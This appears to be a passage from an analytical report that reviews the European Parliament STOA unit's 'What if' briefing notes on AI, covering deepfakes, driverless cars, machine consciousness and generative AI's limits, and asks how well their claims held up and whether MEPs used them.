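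According to Universo Abierto, the study treats scientific exchange as infrastructure in the public interest. It calls for better AI skills among researchers, clearer information on where content comes from, reproducible results, wider inclusion and more European technology. The study's twelve authors made these proposals, although Universo Abierto attributes them to the European Parliament. The proposals are general, and Universo Abierto links none of them to a particular EU law.

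### Two projects, two kinds of participant

The pilot brought together social scientists and specialists in seven very different fields. The contributors to the later study all worked in or around science, in research, policy advice, ethics, publishing, funding and journalism. AI companies were not represented. Someone from one could have told the group what a certified reviewing system would cost, or whether a company would open its model to inspection, though that person would have had an interest in the answer.

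The projects also moved from scenarios to policy in different ways. After the pilot's workshops, the European Parliamentary Research Service turned the results into a legal briefing that identified the laws and other legal instruments that might need changing. Van Woensel and colleagues say the briefing also made recommendations. The science project moved from scenarios to a risk register and then to policy options, so that MEPs could compare different paths. However, the same people imagined the futures, judged the risks and signed the options, which makes shared blind spots harder to catch.

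The pilot has a citation and an acknowledgement in an adopted resolution, but the science study is too new for a fair comparison. Priess-Buchheit spoke about AI and research integrity at a STOA workshop while the study was still forthcoming, according to the programme in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The future of European research*, and the panel scheduled the study's presentation for 9 July 2026 in Strasbourg. These are opportunities to influence MEPs, not yet evidence of influence. In 2016 Delvaux was already writing a report that could include the unit's ideas, whereas the science study still needs an MEP who is writing one.

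## What have the AI briefings said, and how well has it held up?

The unit published at least 23 "What if" notes on AI between November 2016 and April 2026. The table gives their titles without the opening "What if". Most of the dates up to 2020 come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Repository* (2021). Six later dates are approximate, based on the order of the Service's podcast list.

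| Date | What if … |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot? |
| September 2018 | technologies had their own ethical standards? |
| November 2018 | algorithms could abide by ethical principles? |
| March 2020 | artificial intelligence made work obsolete? |
| March 2020 | we could fight coronavirus with artificial intelligence? |
| June 2020 | AI could advance the science surrounding dementia? |
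| November 2020 | AI could help us become "greener"? |
| December 2020 | AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread of Covid-19? |
| December 2020 | artificial intelligence in medical imaging could accelerate Covid-19 treatment? |
| December 2020 | AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus? |
| December 2020 | blockchain could guarantee ethical AI? |
| December 2020 | AI took care of traffic as well as driving? |
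| 2021, before September | objects around us flocked together to become intelligent? |
| 2021, before September | we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence? |
| September 2021 | deepfakes made us doubt everything we see and hear? |
| Late 2021 to 2023 | machines made fairer decisions than humans? |
| Late 2021 to 2023 | AI regulation promoted innovation? |
| Late 2021 to 2023 | AI could make the agri-food sector more resilient? |
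| Late 2021 to 2023 | algorithms decided what we should eat by looking at our DNA? |
| October 2023 | generative artificial intelligence became conscious? |
| November 2024 | Europe championed new AI hardware? |
| November 2025 | generative AI is reaching its limits? |
| April 2026 | AI data centres were put in space? |

The briefings' subjects followed the news. Both briefings from 2018 were about ethics, and four of the nine from 2020 were about Covid-19. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the analysts turned to generative AI and then to the hardware it runs on. In *What if Europe championed new AI hardware?*, Garcia Higuera and Furman (2024) proposed that the EU fund alternatives to graphics processors, such as chips that compute with light, and market them with an "EU Safe AI" label. It is too early to judge that idea, since they expected the new chips to reach the market within a decade.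 The briefings' claims about deepfakes, autonomous machines, machine consciousness and the limits of generative AI are easier to check.

### Deepfakes and their detectors

*What if deepfakes made us doubt everything we see and hear?* (Boucher, 2021) explained deepfakes through generative adversarial networks, in which a producer network makes fake images or video and a detector network is trained to distinguish them from genuine recordings. Each network improves by competing with the other. Boucher concluded that anyone who creates a great producer also creates a great detector.

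This is true only up to a point. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2014, showed that if the detector sees equal numbers of real and fake images, the best possible one gives image *x* this probability of being genuine:

D(*x*) = p(*x*) / (p(*x*) + q(*x*))

Here p(*x*) is how often such an image occurs among real recordings, and q(*x*) is how often the producer makes one. If the producer makes a certain kind of image half as often as it occurs in reality, the detector gives a 67% probability that an example is genuine. If the producer matches reality exactly, that probability is 50% for every image, so even the best detector can only guess. A detector trained this way also learns the mistakes of one producer and may miss those of another.

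The technique was already losing ground when Boucher wrote. Four months earlier, Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI had published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images and teach a network to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new image. Many leading image and video generators have since used diffusion, which does not produce a detector as a by-product.

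Deepfake detectors have had trouble with newer fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested them on fakes that people had shared online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

Boucher's social argument has held up better. He thought deepfakes might do the most damage to the notion of truth, because once people know that deepfakes exist, they can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested a version of this on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. People apparently still trusted video at the time, though that may change as fakes improve.

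Boucher also wrote that most deepfakes so far were pornographic videos of women who had not consented. Mandatory labelling, the note's main remedy, does little about this problem. A label saying the video is fake hardly helps the woman whose face appears in it, and a blackmailer will not add one. Boucher acknowledged that labels and other measures would depend on enforcement and could not deal with every risk.

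Labelling became a legal duty nearly five years later. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act, which cover deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, so it is too early to know how well the marks work.

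The same package of amendments fits the harm to women better. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* describes a new ban on using AI systems to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* advises companies to check their content tools against the ban. It puts pressure on the companies behind the tools, who are easier to find than an anonymous user. The ban will be harder to enforce against software that people run on their own computers.

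### Robots, cars and traffic

The 2016 robot note was inspired by the security chapter of STOA's robotics study. Van Woensel and McCormack were particularly worried about hacking. Machinery controls are often less secure than the company network they are connected to, so an intruder could steal data or take over the machine. A hacked medical device could give a patient a fatal dose. They also pointed out that most fatal accidents with factory robots happen during maintenance, when the robot moves unexpectedly.

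The briefings were too optimistic about driverless cars, at least for Europe. They said that such cars were becoming more common and that Uber planned to replace 160,000 drivers. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but the European Commission's *Autonomous vehicles* (October 2025) still described the benefits for safety, mobility and emissions as potential.

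Household robots are also mostly at the demonstration stage. DLR's *Live robotics demonstration in the European Parliament* reports that a European research network brought 15 AI-based robots to the Parliament on 2 September 2026. Humanoid robots waved at visitors and did household tasks. In Euronews' *AI-powered robots showcased at European Parliament in Brussels* (2026), researchers said humanoids could "eventually" take on factory work.

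Van Woensel and McCormack were right that liability would be the main legal question. They asked whether the driver, the car or the manufacturer would be responsible for an accident. The EU's new product liability rules, which come ten years after the note, make it easier to claim against a manufacturer for a defect, but national traffic law still largely decides what a driver or owner owes. The EU has also set cybersecurity requirements for new vehicles and, in the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, for many other connected products. The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, including robots that assist surgeons, will not apply until August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray.

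*What if AI took care of traffic as well as driving?* (García Higuera, 2021) argued that the real advantage of automated cars might lie in connecting them. A self-driving car assigns every other moving object an "uncertainty area" that covers the places the object might soon be. In heavy traffic, these areas overlap with the car's own path. If each vehicle shares its planned route and the state of its brakes, the areas shrink and all the vehicles can move more freely.

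A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 50 km/h and could do anything from braking at 8 metres per second squared to accelerating at 3. Its possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second and about 22 metres after two. A reliable message that the driver intends to keep a steady speed would remove most of that uncertainty.

García Higuera wrote that if no risk at all is acceptable, automated cars cannot operate in heavy traffic on their own. But no regulator holds human drivers to that standard. Waymo's cars drive in San Francisco and Los Angeles using their own sensors and detailed maps, without the cooperation of the cars around them. Connecting cars to one another may still make traffic safer and smoother, and parliaments remain interested in it. EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, lists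 a recent German brief on moving from individual to cooperative road safety.

The policy advice in the traffic note was unusually specific and has held up well. Garages and fleet operators need data from a car's diagnostic port, but some manufacturers had restricted access to it with security gateways. García Higuera drew on complaints from EGEA, a maintenance-sector association, and wanted the EU to enforce its existing rules on access and extend them to remote access. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers may not add conditions, such as paid registration, to those in the rules. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives owners a right to data from their connected products, including cars, and lets them share it with a repairer.

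### Ants, crowds and chatbots

García Higuera (2023), in *What if generative artificial intelligence became conscious?*, approached the question by comparing different kinds of network.

| Network | Its parts | Links between them | Is the whole conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Simple cells, not conscious | Massive | Yes |
| Ant colony or beehive | Insects without individuality | Very limited | To a very limited degree |
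| Human society | Conscious people | Strong, thanks to language | Apparently not |
| Connected computers | Machines with their own data and rules, not conscious | Not specified | Unlikely |

García Higuera concluded that a network of computers would behave more like a society than a brain, because the computers can hold different data and follow their own rules. By this reasoning, generative AI should be far from individual consciousness.

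The premises do not support this. García Higuera suggested that ant colonies have little consciousness because the ants interact so little. But people interact much more, and by the same account society has no consciousness, so strong interaction is not enough. Something else must explain the difference between a brain and a society, and García Higuera never identifies it in the note. It may be whether the parts are conscious, but in that respect the computers in the table resemble neurons more than people.

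The comparison also bases the note's conclusion on a group of computers connected over the internet, although by the note's own reasoning ChatGPT's neural network is a better candidate for consciousness. García Higuera had described such a network as a colony of simple, massively interconnected cells inspired by the brain. The conclusion also assumes that a single computer is not conscious, which is close to what the note was supposed to establish.

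Another difficulty is that "consciousness" has more than one meaning. García Higuera quoted the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who used "collective consciousness" for the beliefs and feelings that members of a society share. A chatbot trained on the internet reflects such beliefs, but so does an encyclopaedia, so an MEP cannot infer from this whether the chatbot experiences anything.

The conclusion could still be right for other reasons. Two months before the note, Butlin, Long and colleagues published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used several scientific theories of consciousness to list features that a conscious system should have, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system, and then checked existing AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier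 to building one, which is less reassuring than García Higuera's answer.

The policy advice does not depend on whether AI is conscious. García Higuera warned that AI could feed biased information and disinformation back into society and amplify them, as happens in a mob, and he wanted AI regulation to be closely linked to data governance and liability. He feared that a conscious AI might chase "likes" on social media, but an unconscious one will also do this if its developers reward it for likes. The final AI Act contains duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and none of these duties depends on whether a model is conscious.

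### Was generative AI reaching its limits?

Kemp (2025) wrote in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* that scaling up generative models did not appear to eliminate their faults, which included outputs inconsistent with logic or maths. A generative model maps statistical relationships between tokens, which are small pieces of text, images or sound in digital form. This makes it very good at finding patterns, but it can also mistake noise for a pattern and produce bizarre results outside its training data. A printout of its billions of parameters would not explain why it gave a particular answer.

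Kemp therefore wanted the EU to fund hybrid systems that combine this pattern-finding with explicit rules or models of the world. Some add symbolic logic to a neural network, while others train agents in physical or virtual environments, where they learn from the results of their actions. Kemp also recommended AI built for particular fields, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of the Commission's initiatives, Kemp complained, concentrated on using generative AI. The main example was the €700 million GenAI4EU programme.

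Mathematics is the weakest part of Kemp's case. In July 2025, four months before the note, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Within a year of the note, AI had also produced research results that a reader of the note would hardly have expected. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force,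 is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half was still open in late November.

Training gains sped up as well, at least at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company published its record of how well its base models predict unseen samples of its own code. The evaluation organisation METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because under them each further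 gain takes more computing power than the last. METR's result is evidence against the idea that the approach is nearing its limits. It is weaker evidence about whether models make fewer false statements, because a model can get better at predicting text and still make things up.

Kemp does have a good defence, based on the same proofs. To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI has to write out every step of a proof in a formal language. The program then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if one does not. This is the kind of explicit reasoning Kemp wanted to add to generative AI. Kemp also asked how anyone can have confidence in a result without knowing how the model reached it. With a checked proof, readers don't need to trust the model if they trust the checker and have confirmed that the formal statement matches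 the intended claim.

The defence has limits. Kemp had described optimists as expecting accuracy to come from scaling combined with external checks, human or automated, so they can also cite the proofs as support. And the checker only confirms a proof after the AI has found it, which many people thought generative AI could not do.

AI still produces false outputs. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no comparable tool. For example, no program can prove that a chatbot has summarised a court judgment fairly. Kemp's funding advice therefore seems sounder than the forecast behind it, and would seem stronger if it gave priority to ways of checking AI's work in fields such as law and medicine.

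### Did MEPs use the notes?

None of the documents discussed here connects an EU law or a parliamentary resolution to a "What if" note. The closest case is the robotics resolution of February 2017, which Parliament adopted three months after the robot note. In the resolution, MEPs cited STOA's full robotics study but not the note. The note drew on a chapter of that study, so any idea that appears in both the note and the resolution could have reached MEPs through the study.

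The deepfakes briefing could not have originated the proposal for mandatory labels, because Boucher reported that the Parliament had already called for them and that the draft AI Act already included them. The traffic note similarly backed a demand that EGEA was making independently.

A lack of citations is only weak evidence that nobody used the notes. The unit describes them as background material, and an MEP who reads one before a committee meeting has no reason to cite it. It should be easier to find out whether Kemp's note was used, because it contains a specific request to fund alternatives to generative AI in the EU's next long-term budget, which is due to start in 2028.
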